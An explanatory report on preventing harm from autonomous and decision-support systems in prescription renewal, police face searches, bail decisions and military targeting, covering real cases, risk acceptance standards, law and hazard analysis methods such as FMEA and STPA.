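# Avoiding harm in autonomous decision systems in healthcare, justice and security: design priorities and misuse

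## What these systems decide and how they cause harm

An autonomous decision system is software whose output takes effect on a person without a human deciding that case. Decision support software makes a recommendation, but a person formally decides. Health services, courts, police forces and armies now use both. These systems should be designed to avoid harm and put human safety first, but that principle gives an engineer very little to build from. To apply it, engineers first need to understand what the software decides and how a wrong decision can harm someone.

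### Three decisions and their wrong answers

In January 2026 Utah approved the first state programme in the US that lets an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A patient with a chronic condition asks the system, built by the company Doctronic, for another 30, 60 or 90 days of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. Whether the system should approve the renewal depends on what has changed since the clinician prescribed the medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists changes that a pharmacy's dispensing record may not show, including new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant.

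Wrongly approving a refill can keep a patient on a drug that has become dangerous or stopped helping. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who refill without assessment may stay on outdated therapy for months or years. Wrongly refusing a refill also does harm, and the Office cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. By October 2026 the state's experiment also covered pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, as Bruce reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

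A police face search compares a photograph with a large collection of pictures and returns people who look similar. After one such search, Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months of 2025 in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that her lawyer found bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She says she lost her possessions, reputation and health, according to FindLaw. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests made after police relied on face recognition.

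The military case is the gravest, because nobody can reverse a strike the way a doctor can stop a bad prescription or a court can release a prisoner. It is also the least settled. On 28 February 2026 missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, and a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven, a US military AI targeting system, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). As of autumn 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*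 (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision.

### Degrees of autonomy

The amount of work left to a person varies between these decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* required a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase of Utah's pilot. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of recorded AI incidents, describes other arrangements.

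| Degree | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Weighs the output with other evidence, then decides | A face search that returns a possible suspect |
| Acts after approval | Accepts or refuses an action the software has prepared | Utah's prescription renewals in their first phase |
| Acts under supervision | Watches, and may step in | Driver assistance in a car |
| Acts alone | Sees the case only after a complaint or an audit | An Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people |

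Software that recommends actions, or acts only after approval, is decision support, while software that acts without waiting for approval, whether supervised or alone, is an autonomous decision system. Engineers often make the same distinction by saying a person is "in the loop" when the action waits for them and "on the loop" when it doesn't.

Human supervision protects people less than it might seem to. Hoffmann points out that humans are bad at watching passively for long periods. US road-safety investigators also found many crashes in which the car's autopilot returned control less than one second before impact, so the driver, who was formally supervising, had no time to act.

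### How a recommendation becomes the decision

Decision support can fail in a similar way. ETS, the organisation that runs the Test of English for International Communication, used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for somebody else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, so people formally made the decision. They cleared none of the flagged tests, invalidating more than half and classing the rest as questionable. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Even if half of all candidates had cheated, which would be an extraordinary rate, the software would have been wrong about at least 47 of every 97 recordings it flagged.

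Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or verdict one sees. This is an inference from the outcome, since it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

Incentives can produce the same result in people who have the training. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker describes the score as information and leaves the decision to the clinician. But many states require prescribers to check the program, and in some of them police can read its data without a warrant. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score risks losing their licence, while following a mistaken score harms the patient. Hoffmann reports that prescriptions fell even for people with a legitimate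 need.

WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* quotes the chief as saying after the Lipps case that the match was "not an identification", only a potential suspect. A judge had nonetheless signed a warrant. The other grounds for the warrant are in dispute. The police describe further investigative steps independent of AI, whereas Lipps's lawsuit alleges that officers treated the match as probable cause without corroboration, as McConvey reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). Finding out who really decides therefore means looking beyond job descriptions to how often people overrule the software and what happens to them when they do.

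### Where the principle comes from

Medicine has the oldest version of the duty to avoid harm. Hippocratic physicians taught that a doctor should help, or at least do no harm, and licensing boards now enforce a duty derived from that teaching. The Utah Medical Licensing Board cited its responsibility to protect the public when it called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after launch.

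Engineers' professional codes extend the duty to avoid harm from the patient to everyone. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, for instance, requires members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, so a bystander's safety comes before a client's wishes.

The law of war assumes that there will be harm. Its rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and its rule of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Orenstein argues in *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) that this law requires serious study of the Minab strike so that militaries can prevent another. "Avoid harm" means different things in the three fields. A surgeon may injure a patient for the patient's own good, and a soldier may kill an enemy who is a lawful target, so a designer has to state whose harm counts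 and which harms are prohibited.

### Loss, hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers distinguish between losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome the people affected cannot accept, such as death, wrongful detention or untreated illness. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. For example, if a patient has become pregnant and holds a valid renewal for a medicine that can damage a foetus, the hazard already exists. The loss would be an injured child, which may still be prevented if the pharmacist asks about pregnancy or the patient stops taking the drug. Designers work on hazards because they can control whether the renewal goes out, but not whether the pharmacist asks. For the same reason, they prefer to remove a hazard rather than rely on somebody noticing it.

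Risk combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. Residual risk is what remains after all safeguards are in place. It is never zero, so somebody has to accept it, on grounds that others can examine. The list of eligible medicines in Utah's pilot excludes controlled substances and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and outside clinicians had several more removed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy then judged that the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the "limited residual risks". The Office's own analysis gives some reason to doubt this, because it concedes that incomplete information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. The patients who bear the risk are also not necessarily the people who will benefit from the data.

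*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) concludes that a well-performing model is not sufficient for safety and not always necessary. The paper draws on system safety, a field that grew out of aviation and aerospace in the 1950s, and applies the lessons of the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI.

The Lipps case shows how a hazard can arise when one police department hands a search result to another. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo used Clearview AI software to run a face search on a picture from a fake identity card. They passed the result to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had also included the surveillance photographs. As Fargo's police chief explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the face on a fake card need not belong to the person using it. Even flawless software could at best have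 named the person pictured on the card, which would not have told police who was in the bank. The county also had no easy way to tell Fargo's detectives that someone arrested on their warrant was in custody, and they first interviewed Lipps in December.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann sorts the routes to harm into six mechanisms, three intentional and three not.

In harm by design, the developer and the user both intend the harm. Examples include apps that make fake nude images of real people, targeting systems and autonomous weapons. Armies may lawfully use such weapons against combatants, so the aim with weapons is to limit harm to what is necessary. Automation does not guarantee that. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm. In misuse, only the user or operator intends harm, as when state-sponsored hackers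 used ChatGPT for phishing. In an attack, an adversary interferes with the system itself. Most of the recorded attacks took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

AI failure covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. The Arkansas algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated care for more than 19% of the people in its programme. COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants, according to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The English tests and NarxCare are cases of failed human oversight.

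Integration harm is the easiest to overlook, because the software works as intended and the damage comes from using it in that setting. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found it led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase from before. Officers reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest, effects that would arise even if every alert were correct.

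CSET researchers annotated more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of over 1,200 reports, and traced the chain of events from deployment to harm in each. Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from the patterns that recurred in those chains. Because these incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, Hoffmann then classified a new random sample of 200.

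AI failure was the largest group in that sample of 200 incidents, with 89. In another 48, it was unclear from the available information whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. The counts don't add up to 200 because one incident can involve several mechanisms. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, but Hoffmann counts cases that could be either harm by design or integration harm as unintentional, which slightly raises that share.

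The sample describes the database and can't show how often harm occurs in the world. Entries depend on journalism, so striking events and fashionable topics are over-represented, and Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is under-counted. The database may miss much of the harm in healthcare, justice and security. The Arkansas agency and its supplier found the error in the care algorithm only when a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. Without a lawsuit, a similar error gives journalists nothing to report, and military secrecy hides other errors.

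The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and focuses on the most capable models. Many of the systems that Hoffmann describes do a single narrow job, and she finds only a weak link between capability and harm so far. Her scheme suits such systems better because it has separate categories for failed oversight and bad integration, which involve the organisation that deploys the software as well as its developer.

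### Three things people call misuse

Hoffmann uses "misuse" only for malicious acts. In ordinary speech the word covers three problems that call for different defences.

Deliberate abuse by a user means using a working system to cause harm, for example if a police officer searches for a former partner's face. The officer has a valid login and the software works normally, so a more accurate model would only make the abuse more effective.

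People can use a system beyond its approved purpose without malice. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treats face recognition matches as investigative leads only, but a lawsuit accuses a detective of having a man arrested on a match alone. A federal judge let the case proceed in November 2026, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Engineers use the term foreseeable misuse for behaviour that a designer could have predicted from ordinary human habits, such as a busy detective treating a lead as a confirmed identification. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or its data into purposes that nobody approved.

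An outsider may attack a system to extract confidential data, corrupt its output or stop the service. A third party that tested Utah's renewal system by attacking it reported potential vulnerabilities, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. A patient who tricks a renewal system into approving the wrong drug is using ordinary user access to attack the system. The developer can close the loophole, but only the clinic or pharmacy can notice that this patient keeps coming back.

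## Deciding whether to automate and which harms come first

A hospital or police force that never installs the software could avoid all six of Hoffmann's mechanisms, but it would still rely on doctors, judges or officers whose mistakes also harm people. A patient's renewal may lapse because they can't get an appointment, and a defendant may sit in jail because a judge overestimated the danger. Neither case will appear in a database of AI incidents. Anyone deciding whether to automate should therefore compare the proposed system, including the people who will work with it, with how the same cases are handled now.

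Present practice can be poor. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes an American justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge's decisions vary from one day to the next. These failings make automation look attractive, but a fair comparison also includes cheaper improvements, such as more appointments or a simple written rule.

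### Simulated patients

Microsoft researchers published a test of MAI-DxO (the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) in the journal *Science* in October 2026. Most medical AI takes in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO instead starts with very little information, selects questions and tests, and revises its hypotheses as answers arrive. It does this by prompting a language model to act as a panel of doctors who propose and challenge diagnoses.

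The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 admission records from emergency departments. A doctor or an AI system started each case with only a short description. A second language model held the full record and released a finding only when asked for it; *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the study's preprint, calls this model the Gatekeeper. Another model then compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of the journal cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

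The size of the advantage depends heavily on the doctors chosen for comparison. The preprint reported a fourfold lead over physicians who worked without reference materials, while the published lead over physicians who had them is a little more than twofold. Syzov points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) that the study included neither specialists nor whole teams, who normally handle cases as hard as the journal's.

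Much of the gain also came from the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal cases with only a short prompt, and the orchestrator added about four points. It raised the newer GPT-5.5's accuracy on those cases from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the orchestrator. A hospital would therefore need to test the exact combination of model and orchestrator it meant to buy, and test again whenever the supplier changed the model.

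Simulated cases leave out much of ordinary medicine. Everyone in the journal's cases had a disease that somebody eventually identified, so the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose illness in a healthy person or order a needless biopsy. The emergency records cover only admitted patients, so they leave out anyone doctors wrongly sent home. Real patients also forget things and contradict themselves, whereas the Gatekeeper answers from an orderly file. A correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happened to patients.

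Some evidence comes from real care. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that in another *Science* study, OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency cases. The article still recommends such models only as adjuncts until researchers test them on new patients. Google has tried its medical chatbot AMIE in a working primary care clinic, as Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). AMIE took histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison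 group, and with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%.

Microsoft now plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also consult the AI, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The results so far strongly support running that study quickly and offering doctors the system as a second opinion on difficult diagnoses, but only weakly support letting it send a patient home by itself.

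### Defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, which makes it a natural candidate for machine learning. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several years of New York City cases and estimated that its decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here chiefly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

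If the second estimate is right, about 419 of every 1,000 people in jail awaiting trial could have been released without reducing public safety, and rejecting a better system would have kept them in jail. The judges also erred in the other direction, releasing nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. More than half of those released missed their court dates.

Such estimates are difficult to check because jailed defendants cannot miss court or commit crimes outside, so the data include these outcomes only for people whom judges released. If judges jailed some defendants for good reasons that were never recorded, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom, an algorithm trained on the records would wrongly treat those defendants as safe.

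Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 80. Researchers know how all 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them, and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. In the New York data, the algorithm's choices led to less crime than the strict judges' did.

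The method can only add people to jail, so it gives no direct evidence about releasing someone whom every judge would have detained. The large reductions in jailing depend on such releases. The study estimated the missing outcomes for those defendants from released people with similar records, then tested how much the results would change if the jailed defendants were actually more dangerous. Its headline figures are therefore informed estimates. They also assume that the court follows the algorithm, though in practice judges who receive a risk score often override it.

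Later work supports the narrower claim that algorithms predict reoffending well. An earlier experiment had found laypeople as accurate as a statistical tool. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got the same result under similar conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, but algorithms were more accurate than people in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially wide when participants received no immediate feedback on their answers, which is closer to how judges work.

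There is far less public evidence on military targeting. One of the few available assessments is Shabibi's, which found that early American experiments in Somalia showed no sign of reducing harm. Outcomes are even harder to observe than in bail, because commanders can't learn what the people killed in a strike would have done. An army that wants to automate target selection is asking others to accept an irreversible loss based on a comparison that outsiders can't check.

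### Ranking losses that conflict

A system that makes fewer mistakes may still make worse ones, so designers need to rank losses before they count errors. Irreversible losses should come first, since an appeal can correct a refused benefit but cannot help someone who has died. The ranking has to reflect the actual consequence in each case. A patient wrongly refused an allergy tablet suffers an inconvenience that a doctor can fix the next day, but a patient wrongly refused insulin can die within days.

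Many losses are only partly reversible. When North Dakota released Angela Lipps, it could not give back the five months she had spent in jail. Wrongful detention should therefore rank close to death and permanent injury, well above delay or expense. Preventing harm to people should also come before saving money or time, although speed sometimes protects people, as when someone has had a stroke.

Safety engineers rank hazards by risk, which combines severity with probability. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), assigns each hazard one of four severity categories and a probability level, which together determine its risk level. Probability matters in bail decisions too. A judge who considered only severity would jail every defendant, because any of them might kill somebody if released.

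Its top severity category covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage and financial losses of $10 million or more. Designers of systems that make decisions about people should rate financial loss on a separate scale, because otherwise a costly delay could rank beside a death. A combined scale may suit an aircraft programme, where harm and financial loss fall under one budget.

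Engineers can estimate how often each loss will occur, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed court dates are as bad as one unnecessary night in jail, and a developer has a financial interest in the answer. For public systems, a legislature or an accountable public body should rank the losses after hearing from professionals and the people affected. It should put the ranking in writing before anyone sees the system's results, because people who have seen them may be tempted to rank the losses the system causes as the least important. Utah's medical licensing board had no opportunity to give its views before the Doctronic pilot began.

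The military standard requires a representative of the users to agree before officials accept a high or serious risk. But the users are the forces that will operate the equipment, and civilians near a target have no representative in the process.

### The order of safeguards

MIL-STD-882E also sets out how engineers should deal with a hazard they have found, according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* on AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing. The process covers hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. The best option is to choose a design in which the hazard doesn't exist. If that is impossible, engineers change the design to make the harm less likely or less severe, then add features that interrupt it, then add devices that warn people, and rely on procedures and training last. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures* lists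 these options from most to least effective. An earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, had a shorter list in the same order.

Medical device makers follow much the same sequence under ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that covers software as well as equipment (ISO, 2019). According to Marcelo Trevino's guide for auditors, they first try to make the device inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on instructions, warnings and training. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, gives examples of inherent safety such as a single-use device that nobody can use twice and electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch, neither of which depends on staff remembering a rule.

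The same order works for decisions. The table applies it to a drug that becomes dangerous in pregnancy, a facial recognition search that leads to the arrest of a lookalike, and a strike on a building whose use has changed.

| Safeguard | Prescription renewal | Police face search | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Leave drugs that can damage a foetus off the eligible list | Run no search on a picture that may show someone other than the offender | Exclude buildings from the targets the software can propose |
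| Add protective features | Block the renewal until the patient answers questions about pregnancy and new diagnoses | Lock the match out of a warrant application until an officer enters independent evidence | Cancel any proposed target whose images have passed an age limit |
| Warn | Alert the pharmacist to the risk | Mark every result as a lead only | Show the date of the images beside the target |
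| Instruct and train | Teach reviewers what dispensing records omit | Teach detectives how often lookalikes appear | Teach analysts to check for schools and hospitals |

Human review belongs in the bottom row because it leaves the hazard in place and relies on a person noticing it every time, even at the end of a long shift or after a thousand correct results. For example, police in Florence, Kentucky, have a rule that a match is only a lead, and ETS had two reviewers for every flagged test. Human review can still catch errors that no designer foresaw, and software can strengthen it by refusing to act until a person approves. But software can't ensure that the person judges well, which depends on conditions that have to be designed separately.

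Removing a hazard can also remove some of the system's benefits. A patient whose drug is off the list goes back to waiting for an appointment, with the risks that automation was meant to reduce, and a ban on proposing buildings as targets may leave a military headquarters standing. MIL-STD-882E explicitly allows such trade-offs, since it requires engineers to reduce remaining risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. Those limits are also an organisation's easiest excuse for not removing a hazard, so it should record why it rejected each stronger safeguard.

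### How much risk is acceptable

Designers also need to know when to stop reducing risk, which they can't determine from the order of safeguards or a ranking of losses. According to Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a guide by a compliance company, ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk for any device and leaves makers to define their own criteria. The maker writes these into a plan and then judges each risk against them. If a risk stays too high and no further control is practicable, the maker may still justify the device by showing that its medical benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Benefits are considered this late so that makers can't use them to justify leaving out a safeguard that would have worked.

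British safety law uses a different test, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts have held since 1949 that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a second check on face matches costs £60,000 a year and would prevent one wrongful detention. A police force that values the avoided harm at £50,000 can't refuse the check merely because it costs slightly more, but it could refuse a check that cost several million pounds.

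European law on medical devices is stricter in form. It requires makers to reduce every risk as far as possible, even risks that already meet their own criteria. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) describes ALARP as one possible risk management policy and advises makers who must meet the European rule to apply their control options cumulatively. However, a maker need not add a control that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk, such as making a renewal system refuse everyone, which would prevent wrong approvals but give patients no benefit.

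All of these tests face the objection that the people who bear the risk may not have chosen it. A patient in Utah can see a doctor instead of using Doctronic, but Lipps never agreed to appear in a face search, and the children in Minab had no say in how anyone selected targets. Even a system that reduces total harm can injure people whom the old practice would have spared. The New York bail algorithm, for example, would have jailed some defendants whom a judge would have released, and the benefit would have gone to others.

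Present practice also imposes risks without consent, as defenders of automation can point out. Defendants don't choose their judge, and Mullainathan's account suggests that which judge they get matters a great deal. This justifies comparing the risks of automation with those of present practice, but it doesn't justify an agency deciding on behalf of those affected and keeping its reasons secret.

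Britain's Health and Safety Executive tolerates a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers, who have some choice and some reward, but only 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. No comparable figure is in general use for wrongful arrest or wrongly refused care. An agency could still apply the principle by requiring stronger evidence for systems whose subjects can't opt out, and by giving those subjects a say in setting the limit.

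### What the law forbids and regulates

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has already settled some of these questions by banning a short list of uses. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, though they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. Nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI, whose software produced the Lipps match, built its database this way. Police also may not identify people by their faces in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

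The Act allows searches on stored photographs but classes the systems that run them as high-risk, along with many other systems for policing, courts, emergency triage and access to public services. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. They must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and then inform and train users. The engineering standards set the same order, which the Act makes law. Police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the result of a stored-photograph search.

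As of December 2026, these duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for policing and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's bans, however, have applied since February 2025.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its risk rules would therefore not apply to a targeting system such as Maven, although the law of war still would, and governments are separately debating rules for autonomous weapons. If a police force used the same software, the exemption would not cover that use.

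In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information to give recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis of each one independently. A tool that deals directly with patients, as Utah's renewal system does, doesn't meet those conditions. In new guidance in January 2026, the FDA interpreted the exemption more broadly. In its 2022 guidance, it had expected software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

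A developer can thus avoid device review by leaving the decision to a doctor who can see the reasons for the software's recommendation. The exemption gives legal weight to human review, the kind of safeguard that engineers rank last, and a hospital that buys such a tool has to find out for itself whether its doctors have time to review the recommendations.

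## Finding the ways a system can cause harm before it is used

Engineers can remove a hazard only if somebody has noticed it. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards, works best before the system is built. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, cite an estimate that fixing an error in a working system can cost more than 1,500 times as much as fixing it at the requirements stage.

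### Methods that look for failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, analysts ask how each part of a system could fail. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to escape notice). They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number of up to 1,000, and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

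*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) gives a simulated example. A model that predicted sepsis relied heavily on age and white blood cell count but gave little weight to lactate and breathing rate, so it could miss patients with unusual symptoms. The researchers recorded this as a hazard and used a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the failure, its possible effect on patients and the proposed remedies.

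Multiplying scores can rank severe failures below minor ones. Suppose a missed case of sepsis scores 9 for severity and 2 for each of the other two measures, which gives 36. A nuisance alarm that scores 3 for severity and 4 for each of the others gets 48 and ranks higher, even though it isn't fatal. Teams therefore need a separate rule that the most severe failures get attention whatever their combined score.

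A fault tree starts with a loss and works backwards through the events that could combine to cause it. For example, a patient may receive a dangerous refill only if renewal software wrongly approves it and the pharmacist then misses the mistake. If the software wrongly approves 1 in 100 dangerous requests and the pharmacist misses 1 in 10 of those mistakes, multiplying the two gives 1 dangerous refill per 1,000 such requests. But this assumes that the pharmacist checks just as carefully when the software has approved a request. If the pharmacist trusts the software and misses 9 in 10 of its mistakes, the true figure is 9 per 1,000.

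With the older methods, analysts study each part separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. An aircraft battery maker calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Some accidents happen even though no part fails. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and unfolding the legs in flight produced false signals. Engineers could have expected this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, rental cars blocked the ferries because their anti-theft devices disabled any car that moved with its engine off. A search for broken parts would have found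 nothing wrong with those devices.

A face search can go wrong in the same way. The software returns the most similar face in its collection, a detective reports the match accurately, and a judge signs a warrant based on the detective's sworn statement. If the collection has no picture of the offender, police will arrest a lookalike even if everyone followed the rules.

### Four steps from a face search to a warrant

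System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, even if nothing has broken. A police force could apply the method's four steps to face searches before it buys the software.

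The analysts begin by listing possible losses, which they should collect from everyone with a stake in the system. These include the detention of an innocent person and further crimes by an offender who stays free. The analysts then describe the hazards that could lead to each loss. One is an active warrant for someone linked to the crime only by a resemblance. Another is that police stop searching because they wrongly think they have found the offender.

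Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe hazards first and leave their causes until later. "The algorithm is inaccurate" is a poor description of a hazard because it draws attention away from the wrongful warrants that accurate software can also produce. They suggest limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. Here, the constraint is that no warrant may be in force unless evidence other than the face search links the person to the crime.

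Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The police chief sets the rules for searches, a detective requests a search, an operator runs the software, and a judge decides whether to authorize an arrest. Each of them acts on an understanding of the situation, which engineers call a process model, and which can be wrong. The judge's understanding comes mostly from the detective's application. A military analyst's understanding can likewise be wrong if it relies on old satellite images.

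Just drawing the diagram can reveal gaps. For example, an operator who often picks the wrong face has no reason to change if nobody tells them whether earlier matches were right. The diagram shows only that one person can instruct another, so the analysts still have to consider what happens if people ignore their instructions.

In the third step, the analysts take each control action in the diagram and look for ways it could create a hazard. A controller might fail to provide the action when it is needed, or provide it when it would do harm. The action might also come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop too soon or continue too long. The table applies these possibilities to the face search.

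| Control action | When it is unsafe | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator runs a search | Given for a picture that may not show the offender | The software must refuse a request unless the detective records why the picture shows the offender |
| Operator reports a match | Given without saying which picture produced it | Every result must include the searched picture and its source |
| Detective applies for a warrant | Given when the match is the only link to the crime | The application must contain evidence that does not depend on the match |
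| Detective applies for a warrant | Given too early, before checking where the suspect was | The detective must record that check before applying |
| Detective applies for a warrant | Withheld although other evidence is strong | Limits on the use of matches must not block applications that rest on other evidence |
| Police withdraw a warrant | Given too late, after evidence has cleared the suspect | A named officer must withdraw the warrant within a set time and confirm that other forces have removed it |
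| Jail holds the suspect | Continued too long before a detective reviews the case | The jail must notify the force that sought the warrant on the day of the arrest |

The table includes withheld applications because a force that becomes too wary of matches could leave a dangerous offender free.

Finally, the analysts build loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe one might not work. Thomas and colleagues sort the causes into four classes. A controller may decide badly despite good information, as when a detective under pressure to close cases applies for a warrant on a match alone. The information may be misleading, for example if the detective reads an on-screen similarity score of 98% as a 98% chance that this is the offender. A correct instruction may not get through, as when a warrant is withdrawn but stays in another force's database. Or people may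 receive the instruction but carry it out wrongly, for example if officers with a valid warrant arrest someone else with the same name.

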